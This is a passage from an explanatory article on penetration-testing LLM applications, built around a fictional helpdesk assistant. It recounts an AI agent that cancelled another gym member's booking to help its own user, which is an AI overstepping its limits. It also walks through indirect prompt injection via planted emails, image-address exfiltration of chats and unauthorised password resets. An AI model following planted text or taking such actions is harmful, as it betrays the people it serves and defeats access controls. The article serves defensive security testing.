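# How penetration tests expose design flaws in LLM applications

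## What is an LLM application, and what does it mean to penetration-test one?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An LLM application is software that sends text to such a model and uses the output, together with its databases, interfaces and tools. Examples include customer-service chatbots, assistants that search a firm's documents and coding assistants. Many of the companies that build these applications rent a model from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, rather than training one, and write the software around it.

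A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attack on a system that ends in a report of its weaknesses, how severe they are and how to fix them. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), from the US standards institute NIST, advises testers to look for exploitable defects in both the design and the implementation of a system. Design defects matter a great deal in LLM applications. When an application leaks a document or sends a message it should not have sent, the failure is visible in the model's output, but the cause is often how the developers connected the model to the rest of the system.

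### One request through a helpdesk assistant

The running example is a helpdesk assistant that a fictional company gives its staff. Employees reach it through a chat page. It searches company documents, reads email sent to the support address by strangers as well as staff, opens tickets and can reset passwords. The model opens tickets and resets passwords through tools, which are functions that the application lets it call. The company rents the model and wrote the rest of the application itself.

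An employee comes back from leave, finds that her password for the expenses system no longer works, and asks the helpdesk assistant for help. *Penetration Testing LLM-Based Web Applications* (2026), an account by the German security firm cirosec of its recent audits, describes the typical sequence, in which the application retrieves relevant documents, constructs a prompt, receives a response and displays it. The helpdesk assistant does all of this and adds guardrails and a tool call. A guardrail is a check, usually statistical, that tries to block unwanted model input or output. The first guardrail inspects the employee's message and lets it through.

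Next comes the search, which relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that a smaller model computes from a piece of text. Developers usually train that smaller model by contrastive learning, as *Enhancing Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmented Generation for Software Testing* (2026) notes: training pushes the lists for related texts together and the lists for unrelated texts apart. Before launch, the company cut its documents into passages, computed an embedding for each and put them in a vector database, which is a database built to find the stored lists closest to a new one. Now the application computes an embedding *q* for the employee's message and scores each passage *d* by cosine similarity:

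cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The score is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. For example, using three numbers instead of hundreds, a message at (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) scores 0.98 against a password guide at (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) and 0.24 against a canteen menu at (0.1, 0.9, 0.1). The database returns the few highest-scoring passages, say five. The score measures only resemblance, so it doesn't take into account who wrote a passage or who may read it.

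The application then assembles the context window, which is all the text the model receives for one answer. It joins the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, including a rule that staff may reset only their own passwords), the conversation, the five passages and a description of the tools. Searching first and then generating an answer is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) describes the application as combining the query *p*, the system prompt *p*ₛ and the retrieved documents *D*ₖ into one augmented prompt *p*′. The response is *r* = *f*(*p*′), where *f* is the model. Because *f* takes only one argument, the text of *p*′ itself has to convey any distinction the developer intended between *p*ₛ and *D*ₖ.

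On the first call, the model outputs a line in an agreed format that names the reset tool and the employee's account. The model has no direct connection to the password system, so ordinary code reads the line, runs the reset, receives a one-time link and adds it to the context window. On the second call, the model writes an answer containing the link. The link goes into the chat because an employee who cannot log in may not be able to read email either. Another guardrail inspects the answer, and the chat page turns its formatting marks into headings, links and images.

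Testers call anything that supplies text to the model a source, and anything that uses the model's output a sink. This request had at least three sources (the employee, the document store and the reset tool's reply) and two sinks that matter for security (the code that runs tools and the page that displays answers).

### Why text can work as an instruction

Older systems have suffered from mixing commands with data too. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024), the security writer Bruce Schneier describes a telephone network that carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. AT&T fixed this by giving the commands their own channel. SQL injection is a similar problem, in which text typed into a web form reaches the database as a command. Developers fix it with parameterised queries, which send the command and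 the typed values separately so that the database never interprets a value as a command.

LLMs have no equivalent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection misleads defenders because it suggests that a complete fix exists. A model only predicts the next token. Labelling the parts of a prompt makes an attack harder, as does training the model to give the system prompt priority over a retrieved document. But the labels are themselves tokens, and the priority is a learned tendency that some wording may overcome.

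A model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. In an ordinary LLM, the word "reset" becomes the same list whether it appears in the system prompt or in a stranger's email. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes an architecture that rotates the lists for data, so that they differ from the lists for instructions from the start. In its experiments, models with this architecture separated instructions from data better, even without dedicated safety training. How a model uses the difference still depends on its training, so the architecture does not give the guarantee that a parameterised query does.

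A direct result is prompt injection, which is text that makes a model act against its developer's intent. It is direct when the attacker types it, as when an employee uses the chat page to get round the rule about passwords. It is indirect when it arrives in a document, web page or message that the model reads. David C's example is a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. An email from outside could do the same to the helpdesk assistant. Its sender has no account and has never seen the chat page, but the model reads the email in the same context window as the developer's instructions and can call the reset tool. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a privileged component that acts for an unprivileged outsider. David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should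 limit the harm an attack can do, because they cannot rule the attack out.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports how often these attacks succeeded in a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. Participants controlled one slot in outside data, such as the body of an email, and had to trigger a specified harmful action. In nearly all scenarios, they also had to leave no trace of the action in the model's final answer. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models are now a generation or more old, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the contest up to August 2026.

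Even the lowest of these rates could leave a mailbox at risk from a persistent attacker. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 200 emails would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and attackers in the contest had the advantage of seeing the preceding conversation and knowing exactly which tool call to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of real-world success rates.

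There is less evidence from actual incidents. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, put prompt injection first in its 2026 list of risks to LLM applications. Ranked by raw incident counts alone, it would have missed the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP explains that teams fight injection hard, so few clean cases reach public databases. That may well be right, but the count would look the same if practitioners overrated the risk. The practical advice depends less on which explanation is correct. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, urges developers to assume that AI will sometimes fail and to put enforceable controls around what it can reach, and a penetration test of an LLM application largely tests those controls.

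### The stages of a test

The company and the testers first agree in writing what the testers may attack, what they must leave alone and what happens if something breaks. NIST calls this document the rules of engagement when it also permits acts that company policy normally forbids. If part of the system runs on somebody else's network, the owner of that network usually has to consent too. For the helpdesk assistant, that owner is probably the model's provider. NCC Group's *The seven phases of a penetration test* recommends having a test environment ready. A copy of the assistant with invented staff accounts lets testers trigger resets without locking anyone out, though NIST warns that differences between a copy and the live system can hide weaknesses.

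For an LLM application, the scope also has to name the data sources. 7ASecurity's *LLM Pentesting Checklist* (2026) covers the model, its plugins and its data sources as well as its text output. If the helpdesk's testers are allowed to type in the chat but not to plant a document or email the support address, they can find direct injection but will miss most indirect injection.

In reconnaissance, which NIST calls discovery, testers work out what they could attack by identifying which sources feed the context window, which tools exist, and what the chat page will render. Threat modelling is the formal way of turning these findings into a list of possible attacks. The testers then attack, and each success tends to reveal something new that sends them back to reconnaissance. Most penetration tests look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness would. cirosec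 describes an application whose browser policy allowed images from outside servers, which testers usually rate as a minor fault. Combined with prompt injection, it provided a way to send customers' email addresses out of the company. Because a model's output varies from run to run, an attack can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, so a careful tester records the number of tries along with the result.

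The report describes each weakness, rates its risk and recommends a repair. NIST also asks testers to look for root causes, and lists architectural weaknesses among the common ones. A retest after the repair confirms the fix only if it repeats the original test. This is harder with LLM applications than with ordinary software because the provider may have replaced the model in the meantime. If an attack then fails, the new model may be more responsible than the repair.

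Vulnerability scans and code reviews resemble penetration tests. A vulnerability scan is an automated search for known weaknesses. It reports weaknesses that may exist, whereas a penetration tester exploits them to prove that they do. The NCSC's *Vulnerability scanning tools and services* advises that scanning cannot match manual testing in breadth or depth. A scanner might flag an outdated library on the helpdesk's web server, but it would miss that strangers' mail shares a context window with the reset tool, because that arrangement is specific to this company. A code review examines the source code without attacking anything, and can catch mistakes that no tester would find from outside.

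Finally, model red teaming tests the model itself, often across many simulated settings, as in the Gray Swan contest. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* covers model testing and application testing in separate chapters, and cirosec considers them different specialties. A company can use red teaming to choose which model to rent, but not to find out whether its own reset tool will accept the finance director's account name.

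### Testing with and without inside knowledge

In black-box testing, testers work without the source code; in white-box testing, they analyse it directly; and in grey-box testing, they combine the two approaches. NIST considers white-box testing more efficient for most custom software, but recommends black-box techniques for finding defects in the interfaces between components, which white-box testing cannot detect. Many of the problems in LLM applications occur at those interfaces.

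A black-box tester, who works only from outside, may get the helpdesk assistant to print its system prompt but cannot be sure the text is genuine, because models also invent plausible text. With the real prompt, the tool definitions and the logs of each context window, the tester can check within minutes and can also see which passage caused a bad answer. For this reason, cirosec read the source code and configuration of the component that renders answers before choosing attacks, instead of trying many in batches to see which worked.

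How much testers know about the system is separate from what access they start with. An employee with a login and a stranger with only the support address can reach different parts of the helpdesk assistant, and a thorough test covers both. When the same people run both tests, NIST suggests doing the outsider's first so that inside information does not influence it.

### Design flaws and coding bugs

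A design flaw is a weakness in how a system is structured, which remains even if every line of code does what its author intended. In the helpdesk assistant, only the system prompt contains the rule that employees may reset only their own passwords. The reset tool accepts any account name the model outputs and runs with credentials that can reset every account in the company. An employee whose message overrides the rule therefore receives a working link to a colleague's account. cirosec often finds such broad credentials, because passing each user's own rights through to the tools is complicated.

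The fix is for the application to take the account name from the employee's login session, so that nothing in the chat can change whose password the tool resets. Rewording the prompt would not change the design. Outside email has no login session, so the reset tool should be unavailable while the assistant reads it. This agrees with a rule David C quotes with approval, that a model processing a party's text drops to that party's privileges.

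A coding bug is a mistake in carrying out a design, which a programmer can correct without changing the design. Suppose the reset link should expire after 15 minutes, and the programmer writes this as 900,000 milliseconds. If the server treats the value as seconds, links stay valid for more than ten days. Changing one number fixes it. The distinction is not always clear. The same missing check on the account name would be a bug if the design had included the check and the programmer had forgotten it, so testers who see only the behaviour may have to ask the developers what they intended.

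Shift-left means doing security work earlier in development, before release. For the helpdesk assistant, it would mean asking who supplies the account name while the reset tool is still being designed.

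## How does a tester get from a bad answer to a design flaw?

Suppose a tester uses an outside account to send a company an email containing a link to a login page the company does not own. The tester then logs in as an employee and asks the helpdesk assistant what a supplier's latest email said, and the answer ends with that link. The company might respond to this finding alone with a small fix, such as a line in the system prompt telling the model to leave out links from email. The tester still has to find out what else an outsider's email can affect and which design decision allowed this.

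### Mapping the application

The tester first draws the data flows, with a box for each component (chat page, application code, model, document store, mailbox, ticket system, password system) and an arrow wherever text or a command passes between them. The tester then marks the trust boundaries, where data or commands pass between parties with different rights. One boundary lies between the internet and the support mailbox, and another between the application and the password system.

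Inside knowledge makes this much quicker. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, NCC Group, 2024) recommends giving testers the initial prompts, the expected data formats and documentation of every system that feeds the model or uses its output. Testers should also have an expert to question, because an interview can answer some questions with less effort than an attack. Drawing the system sometimes exposes a problem before any attack begins. *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, reports that agents can frequently do more than their product teams intended, because functions that look harmless separately give the agent broader abilities when combined.

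Next, the tester lists the sources and sinks, some of which are easy to miss. *From Prompts to Pwns*, a talk by two members of NVIDIA's security staff (Lynch and Harang, 2025), lists tool descriptions and memory carried over between sessions as sources, and logs and the vector database as sinks. Conversation history is on both lists because the model's answer to one message becomes part of its input for the next.

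For each source, the tester asks who can write to it. An attack needs a way to get text to the model and a harmful effect that the text can trigger, so the tester first attacks the paths that have both. For example, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how Trail of Bits audited Perplexity's AI browser by mapping its trust zones and data paths, then developing attacks from them.

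When an attack succeeds, the tester works backwards from the sink. The chat page displayed the fake login link because the page accepts links to any address. The model produced the link because an email in its context window contained it. The email was there because the assistant reads the support mailbox, which anyone can write to, during employees' chats. At each step, the tester asks whether somebody chose this arrangement and what would have happened under a different one.

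### How much trust a model deserves

Other components can trust conventional software because its developers wrote the code and it follows the same rules for every user. An LLM's output depends on whatever text is in its context window, including text from strangers. David Brauchler's *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a 2025 talk for NCC Group at the Black Hat security conference, starts from the premise that an LLM should be trusted "exactly as much as the least trusted input it receives". NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* gives the example of a model that reads a developer's fixed instructions, a user's message and public product reviews. For security purposes, its output is only as trustworthy as the reviews.

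The rule can be written with sets. If *R*(*s*) is the set of actions that the author of source *s* may take, a model that reads sources *s*₁ to *s*ₖ should have at most these rights:

*R*(model) = *R*(*s*₁) ∩ *R*(*s*₂) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*s*ₖ)

The model may do only what everyone whose text is in its context window may do. Sets of permissions work better here than ranked trust levels, because two employees can have the same trust level even though neither may reset the other's password. If one employee's text is in the other's context window, their permissions have no password reset in common, so the model may not reset either password. NCC Group calls an attack between users at the same level cross-user prompt injection, its preferred name for indirect injection. An attacker can gain higher privileges through excessive agency, where the model can call functions that its user has no right to call.

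Trust-flow tracking, the first of three methods in Brauchler's talk, applies the premise to the whole drawing. The tester labels each source with its least trusted author, gives the model's output the same label, and follows that output into every component that uses it. Suppose an employee asks about an outside email and requests a password reset five minutes later. The summary of the email is still in the conversation, so the reset request reaches a model that now has a stranger's rights. The same applies to what Brauchler calls watchdog models, which check the input or output of other models, because a watchdog that reads the stranger's email can be manipulated by it too.

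How far a tester can follow these flows depends on how freely the model acts. Lynch and Harang explain that with a fixed chain of model calls, the developer knows the entire flow in advance. If the chain branches, a tester can still trace every path. Once an agent can loop, choosing each step from the result of the last, the number of paths grows exponentially and nobody can list them all. Instead of tracing every path, a tester can apply Lynch and Harang's rule, "once tainted, always untrusted", and treat everything the agent does after its first untrusted input as suspect.

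The premise is a cautious rule for granting permissions. Most planted instructions fail. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) discusses July 2026 figures in which a single attempt against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of such attacks. Giving models like these no more authority than a spammer may seem excessive. It also makes an assistant less useful, since it loses nearly all its tools after reading one outside email.

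The argument for the rule is that a sender can try again with almost no effort, while the company may be unable to undo the result. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about LLMs, commented that 6,000 failed injection attempts were no guarantee that a more sophisticated approach would fail. Despite those failures, he advises against production systems in which an injection could do irreversible damage. On that reasoning, the rule matters most for the reset tool and less for the ticket tool, where a false ticket wastes a few minutes of somebody's time.

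### Filling in a source and sink matrix

Brauchler's second method is a table with a column for each source and a row for each sink. Each cell names the harm an attacker's text could cause if it travelled from that source to that sink. In Brauchler's example, a user's own messages count as harmless when they reach chat answers, presumably because users can mislead only themselves there. The same messages count as excessive agency when they reach a tool that writes internal configuration. The table is meant to identify attackers who can write to a source whose text ends up at a sink they want to reach.

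In this example, any employee can add documents to the helpdesk assistant's store. The assistant reads each email on arrival to open a ticket, and again if an employee asks about it. The chat page loads images from any server.

| Sink | Employee's own message | Document store (any employee can write) | Support mailbox (anyone can write) | Reset tool's reply (only the password system writes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
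| Employee who reads the answer | None: employees mislead only themselves | False advice from a colleague | False advice or a fake login link from a stranger | None: no attacker writes this text |
| Chat page | None: employees can already copy their own chats | A colleague sends the conversation to an outside server | A stranger sends the conversation to an outside server | The conversation now contains a working reset link |
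| Ticket tool | None: employees may open tickets anyway | Tickets that the reader never requested | A stranger's claims appear as the assistant's findings | The reset link ends up in a ticket that support staff can read |
| Reset tool | A reset link for a colleague's account | Resets that the reader never requested | Resets that lock staff out | None: no attacker writes this text |

The bottom row shows the first design flaw. Three groups of people with very different rights can all cause a password reset, because the model's output is enough to start one. The repair described earlier for the reset tool, taking the account name from the login session, stops employees from getting into a colleague's account. It doesn't clear the cell for the document store, because a planted passage could still make the assistant reset the password of whoever is reading it. NCC Group recommends that users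 confirm such actions through something the model does not control, such as a button on the page. Incoming email still needs the other repair described earlier, making the reset tool unavailable.

The second flaw appears in the row for the chat page. When a browser loads an image, it sends the server any text contained in the image's web address. Since the page accepts images from any server, a planted instruction could use an image address to send the conversation to a stranger. That conversation may contain a working reset link, because the designers chose to pass the link through the model. If an email the employee asked about earlier contained such an instruction, a stranger could take over the employee's account.

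Changing either decision blocks that path. The page could load images only from the company's own servers, or ordinary code could insert the reset link into the page after the model has finished, so that the model handles only a placeholder. nccdavid describes this kind of swap as a way to keep untrusted text away from a model with powerful tools, and it also works for secrets.

This second flaw involves two columns, which is a weakness of the matrix: a tester who reads one cell at a time can miss it. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) deals with combinations more directly. It divides a browser with a built-in agent into four trust zones: the chat, outside servers such as the model provider's, the websites the user visits, and the wider internet. Between them it identifies four classes of unwanted data path:

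- outside text entering the chat
- private data entering the chat from websites
- data from the chat changing something on those websites or in the browsing history
- data from the chat leaving for the wider internet.

Text from outside sources can by itself cause an agent to give false answers. If the agent can also send data out, the text can make it leak the chat. If it can fetch private data as well, an attacker can steal information from sites where the user is logged in. Trail of Bits carried out attacks of each kind on several real products, which it does not name because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. It considers inadequate isolation the root cause. A tester who has filled in the helpdesk matrix can look for the same combinations by checking which columns bring in an attacker's text, which bring in secrets, and which rows send data out.

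### Treating the model as an attacker

In the third method, models as threat actors (MATA), Brauchler tells testers to imagine that a threat actor has replaced every model in the application and to work out what damage would follow, without analyzing the attacker's text. In the helpdesk assistant, a hostile person would read each context window and type the output. This person could reset every account in the company and put any link on the chat page, but could not delete documents, because the application provides no tool for that. The tester can list this worst-case damage without a successful attack.

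MATA does not require removing the model. nccdavid, who set out the method in February 2024, discusses a factory in which a model decides when conditions are dangerous enough to stop production. A hostile model could kill people by keeping the machines running. The solution is to add fixed checks that can stop production under conditions known to be dangerous, whatever the model decides.

Brauchler also offers a narrower version that treats a model as hostile only when it receives untrusted data. The difference matters for agents. ZwillGen recounts an Australian case in which a gym member asked an AI assistant to book a class. The agent tried out a cancellation function on another member's place, and its user moved up the waiting list. In this account nobody had planted any text, so a tester using the narrower version or a matrix of attackers' sources would not have predicted the harm. A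 tester using the broad version would have, because a hostile person in the agent's position could also have cancelled other members' places.

Almost any model with useful tools looks dangerous under the broad version, and nccdavid concedes that the safest arrangement, a model that only takes text from a user and returns an answer, is of limited use. The list of harms also does not show which are likely, so testers still need attacks to decide which repairs are urgent.

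### The root-cause test

After a successful attack, it also helps the tester locate the fault to imagine or try the same attack with a different model or a reworded system prompt. If the harm would still be possible, even if less likely, the flaw lies in the design. A better model might output the harmful tool call once in 500 attempts instead of once in 30, but the reset tool would still execute it.

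With white-box access, a tester can try this directly by replacing the model with a stub, a few lines of code that always output the harmful call. If the password system carries out the reset, the fault is outside the model. One run is usually enough because this part of the application is ordinary code that behaves the same way every time.

The test can give different results for answers that look alike. Suppose the assistant falsely tells an employee that passwords never expire. If the retrieved passages were correct and the model invented the rule, a better model might well get it right, so the fault lies mainly with the model. If the rule came from a document planted by a colleague, any model that follows its documents will repeat it, so the company has to reconsider who can add documents or which ones the assistant treats as authoritative.

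Vendors sometimes block the prompts used in an attack without fixing the design flaw behind it. At Black Hat in 2025, researchers from the security firm Zenity used emails to make a customer-service agent, built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, send them customer records. According to SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025), Microsoft's fix stopped those prompts from working. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury did not think this solved the problem, since an attacker can phrase the same instructions differently. The root-cause test supports his view, because blocking some phrases does not change the agent's ability to read email from strangers, access customer records and send messages.

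Testers can also learn from keeping the same model and changing its surroundings. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attack attempts failed in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no added safeguards, attacks had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. The two settings differed in more than one way, so the figures do not isolate a cause, but they do show that a model's resistance in one application is a poor guide to its resistance in another.

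A coding bug in the surrounding software, such as a forgotten check on the account name, also remains when the model is changed, so the tester still has to compare the code with the intended design. ZwillGen separates its findings into conventional vulnerabilities, unsafe model behaviour, faults in how the system coordinates its parts, and product-design choices, because each needs a different response. It keeps the prompts, tool calls, logs and configuration changes behind each one so others can reproduce the finding.

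It is harder to establish how often the design is the root cause. In *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures*, Brauchler writes that the most damaging risks come from mistaken assumptions about how AI systems interact with conventional components, and rarely from the model itself. Brauchler bases this on experience with dozens of applications but has published no counts, and NCC Group sells this kind of testing. Lynch and Harang at NVIDIA independently reached a similar view, that most AI vulnerabilities cause real harm only when combined with a conventional vulnerability.

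### How many attempts are enough?

Unlike the stub, a real model may resist an attack several times and then give in. Let *p* be the probability that one attempt succeeds. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 5% and *n* = 20, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so an attacker who sent 20 emails would probably get through. A tester who tried the attack once would miss the weakness 95% of the time, and would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

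A run of failures does not show that *p* is zero. Suppose all 60 attempts on a path fail. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which 60 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 4.9%. The rule of three, a common shortcut, divides 3 by the number of attempts and gives 5%. So even after 60 failures, the path could have a weakness that would almost certainly let an attacker in within 100 attempts.

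Published results show how far real attempts are from being independent. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) repeated five attacks 25 times each against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports more recent results from a Gray Swan benchmark. The table compares both sets of results with what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

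| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Observed success | Formula | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | 80% | nearly 100% | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% | VentureBeat |
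| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% | Schneier |

The formula's predictions are too high in every row. A likely reason is that each benchmark averages over easy and hard targets. If half of an application's paths have a 10% success rate per attempt and the other half are closed, the average is 5%, and the formula predicts a 64% chance of success within 20 attempts. The true chance for a path picked at random is half of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 44%, and it never exceeds 50% however many attempts the attacker makes.

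Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation for attempts to get harmful answers out of a model. They assume that each target has its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters *α* and *β*. For a large number of attempts *N*, the share of targets on which at least one attempt has succeeded is then approximately:

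1 − [Γ(*α* + *β*) / Γ(*β*)] *N*^(−*α*)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The share of unbroken targets shrinks as a power of *N*, much more slowly than the exponential decline in the simple formula. A small *α* means many targets are very hard to break. Using 100 attempts per target, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a baseline method.

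Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. People learn from failures and change their approach. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest new one. Small changes can also matter. One attack in the Comet audit stopped working when Trail of Bits corrected its spelling mistakes. Sixty repetitions of one wording therefore bound the success rate of that wording only, and another wording could succeed far more often.

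A tester should therefore record successes and attempts separately for each path, along with the wordings used and the model version, instead of reporting one pooled rate. Testing the model alone takes many attempts. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 1,500 consecutive failures to show that a path's success rate is below 0.2%. The helpdesk matrix has eleven cells with a possible harm, so testing them all would take roughly 16,500 attempts, and the provider might replace the model before the tester finished. If the application enforces the limit in ordinary code, the tester can check it with the stub in a few runs.

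## Who can read from a RAG pipeline's document store, and who can write to it?

The helpdesk matrix listed who could write to the document store but not who could read it. That hardly mattered while the store held only password guides and canteen menus. But if the company adds its personnel files so that managers can ask about leave and pay, an employee who asks about bonuses may get an answer drawn from a colleague's salary letter, because the search ignores permissions.

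*Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team* lists insecure access to RAG stores among the three most significant findings from the team's assessments of dozens of applications. The team commonly finds that users can read documents they have no right to see and that too many people can write to the store.

### How documents reach the wrong readers

A program called a connector copies text into the RAG store from systems such as Confluence or Google Workspace. The originals stay in those systems, which check permissions whenever a user opens a file. NVIDIA describes three ways the permissions go wrong.

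The permissions may already be wrong in the original system. For example, somebody may have shared a folder of salary letters with the whole company. Few employees would have come across it, but semantic search retrieves the letters for anyone who asks about pay. The assistant is applying the permissions it received, so they should be fixed in the original system. Folder owners should review their sharing settings before the connector first runs.

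The connector may have too much access. It logs in with a token, a credential that programs use in place of a password, and developers often give it a token that can read every document because it has to copy them all. If the connector then saves only the text, the store has no record of who could open the original, and every user of the assistant in effect gets the connector's read access. The fix for this design flaw is to copy each document's access list along with its text and check the user's identity against that list at every search.

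Permission changes may also reach the store late. *Quantifying the Intrusiveness of Retrofitting Retrieval-Augmented Generation onto Legacy Software Systems* (2026) measured this delay for changes to text. The program checked for changes every two seconds, and they reached the index after 0.9 seconds on average and 2.0 seconds at most. A change can come at any point in the cycle, so the average wait is about half the interval. If the connector copies permissions once a night, a permission change therefore takes about 12 hours on average to reach the store, and up to 24. An employee who moves from HR to sales at nine in the morning could still get answers drawn from salary letters until the copy runs at midnight. The company can shorten the interval, or have the application check in the original system, just before it builds the context window, whether the user may still open each of the five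 passages.

### Checking with two accounts and a marked document

A tester can look for all three causes with two accounts and one document. The company places a file in a folder that only HR may open. The file contains an invented fact that appears nowhere else, for example that the Larkspur allowance is 4,317 euros. Only one of the test accounts belongs to the HR group. After the connector has run, the tester asks from both accounts how much the Larkspur allowance is.

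The HR account should get the figure, which shows that the document is in the store and the search can find it. If the other account gets it too, access control has failed. If it doesn't, the tester still has to check the context window log, because the model may have received the passage but left it out of this answer.

The HR account matters because a tester with only an unprivileged account can mistake poor search for good security. *MemArena* (2026) tested assistants that keep personal memories and found that they withheld protected facts because they didn't have the facts, not because they enforced permissions. With one search method, the record containing the answer fell outside the top ten results for 76.7% of 73 protected questions.

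When the check fails, the tester tries to open the original file with the unprivileged account. If it opens, the permission was wrong at the source. If it doesn't, the tester looks at the access list stored with the passage. The likely cause is the connector if the list is missing, or a delay if the list is old. To measure the delay, the tester removes the HR account's access in the original system and repeats the question every few minutes until the figure disappears. *AuthorityLens* (2026), which sets out checks for agent systems, similarly requires that removing one user's right to query leave the index and everyone else's permissions unchanged. For the helpdesk assistant, that means keeping a second HR account whose access never changes. If that account also loses the figure, something other than the permission change removed the document.

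### When four of five passages are forbidden

Suppose an employee in sales asks what happens to her bonus if she leaves in March. Four of the five passages closest to her question are severance letters that only HR may read. The other, ranked third, is a page of the staff handbook, which she may read. Four more handbook passages that she may read rank sixth, ninth, fourteenth and twenty-first. The company could tell the model to withhold the letters, or it could remove them after the search or exclude them before it.

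| Method | Forbidden passages that leave the database | Forbidden passages the model reads | Permitted passages the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model withholds them | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Filter after search, 5 fetched | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Filter after search, 25 fetched | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Filter before search | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Telling the model to withhold the letters is the worst option on both counts. The letters take up four of the five places, so the model has only one useful passage to answer from, and whether it withholds the letters depends on a learned tendency. If it complied 99% of the time, a thousand such questions would still cause about ten leaks. Even a refusal can reveal information, since "I can't discuss the severance letters" confirms that they exist. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, argues more generally that permission rules can hardly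 constrain a model once it has the text.

*ARBITER* (2025) reports access-control accuracy of 0.42 to 0.46 when several models, including Phi4 and DeepSeek-r1, were given retrieved text without any filtering. A static filter did best, with precision of 0.87 to 0.92 and recall of 0.93 to 0.99. Current models would probably comply with access rules more often, but without a filter they would still receive the restricted text.

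Filtering after the search keeps the letters from the model but loses answers. The application fetches five passages, drops four, and never sees the handbook pages further down. The usual remedy is to fetch more than it needs. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, give the exact condition for when this works. If the application wants *k* passages and fetches *αk*, it ends up with too few exactly when the hidden share of the fetched passages, *h*, satisfies:

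*h* > 1 − 1/*α*

With *k* = 5 and *α* = 5, the limit is 80%. Of the first 25 passages, 20 are forbidden to the sales employee, so she gets exactly five. If one more of the 25 were a severance letter, she would get four. For a contractor who may read one document in a hundred, the application would need to fetch 500 passages on average to find five.

The loss can become severe as a store grows. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) fetched five times as many passages as they needed, then filtered them. Recall@5, the share of relevant passages that reach the final five, was 1.000 with 100 passages in the store, 0.100 with 1,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. Recall fell in inverse proportion to the store's size, probably partly because the test data was artificial. The loss should be smaller in a real company, where the documents an employee may read tend to be about her own work, but it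 needs to be measured.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes filtering after the search as the easiest method to build and the weakest. By the time the filter runs, the database has already returned the forbidden text, so if the filter fails, nothing else keeps that text from reaching the model.

### Filtering before the search

A database that filters first searches only the passages the user may read. Arceo and Narsing write the requirement as a set. For a question *q*, a user *u* and a store *D*, the search should return:

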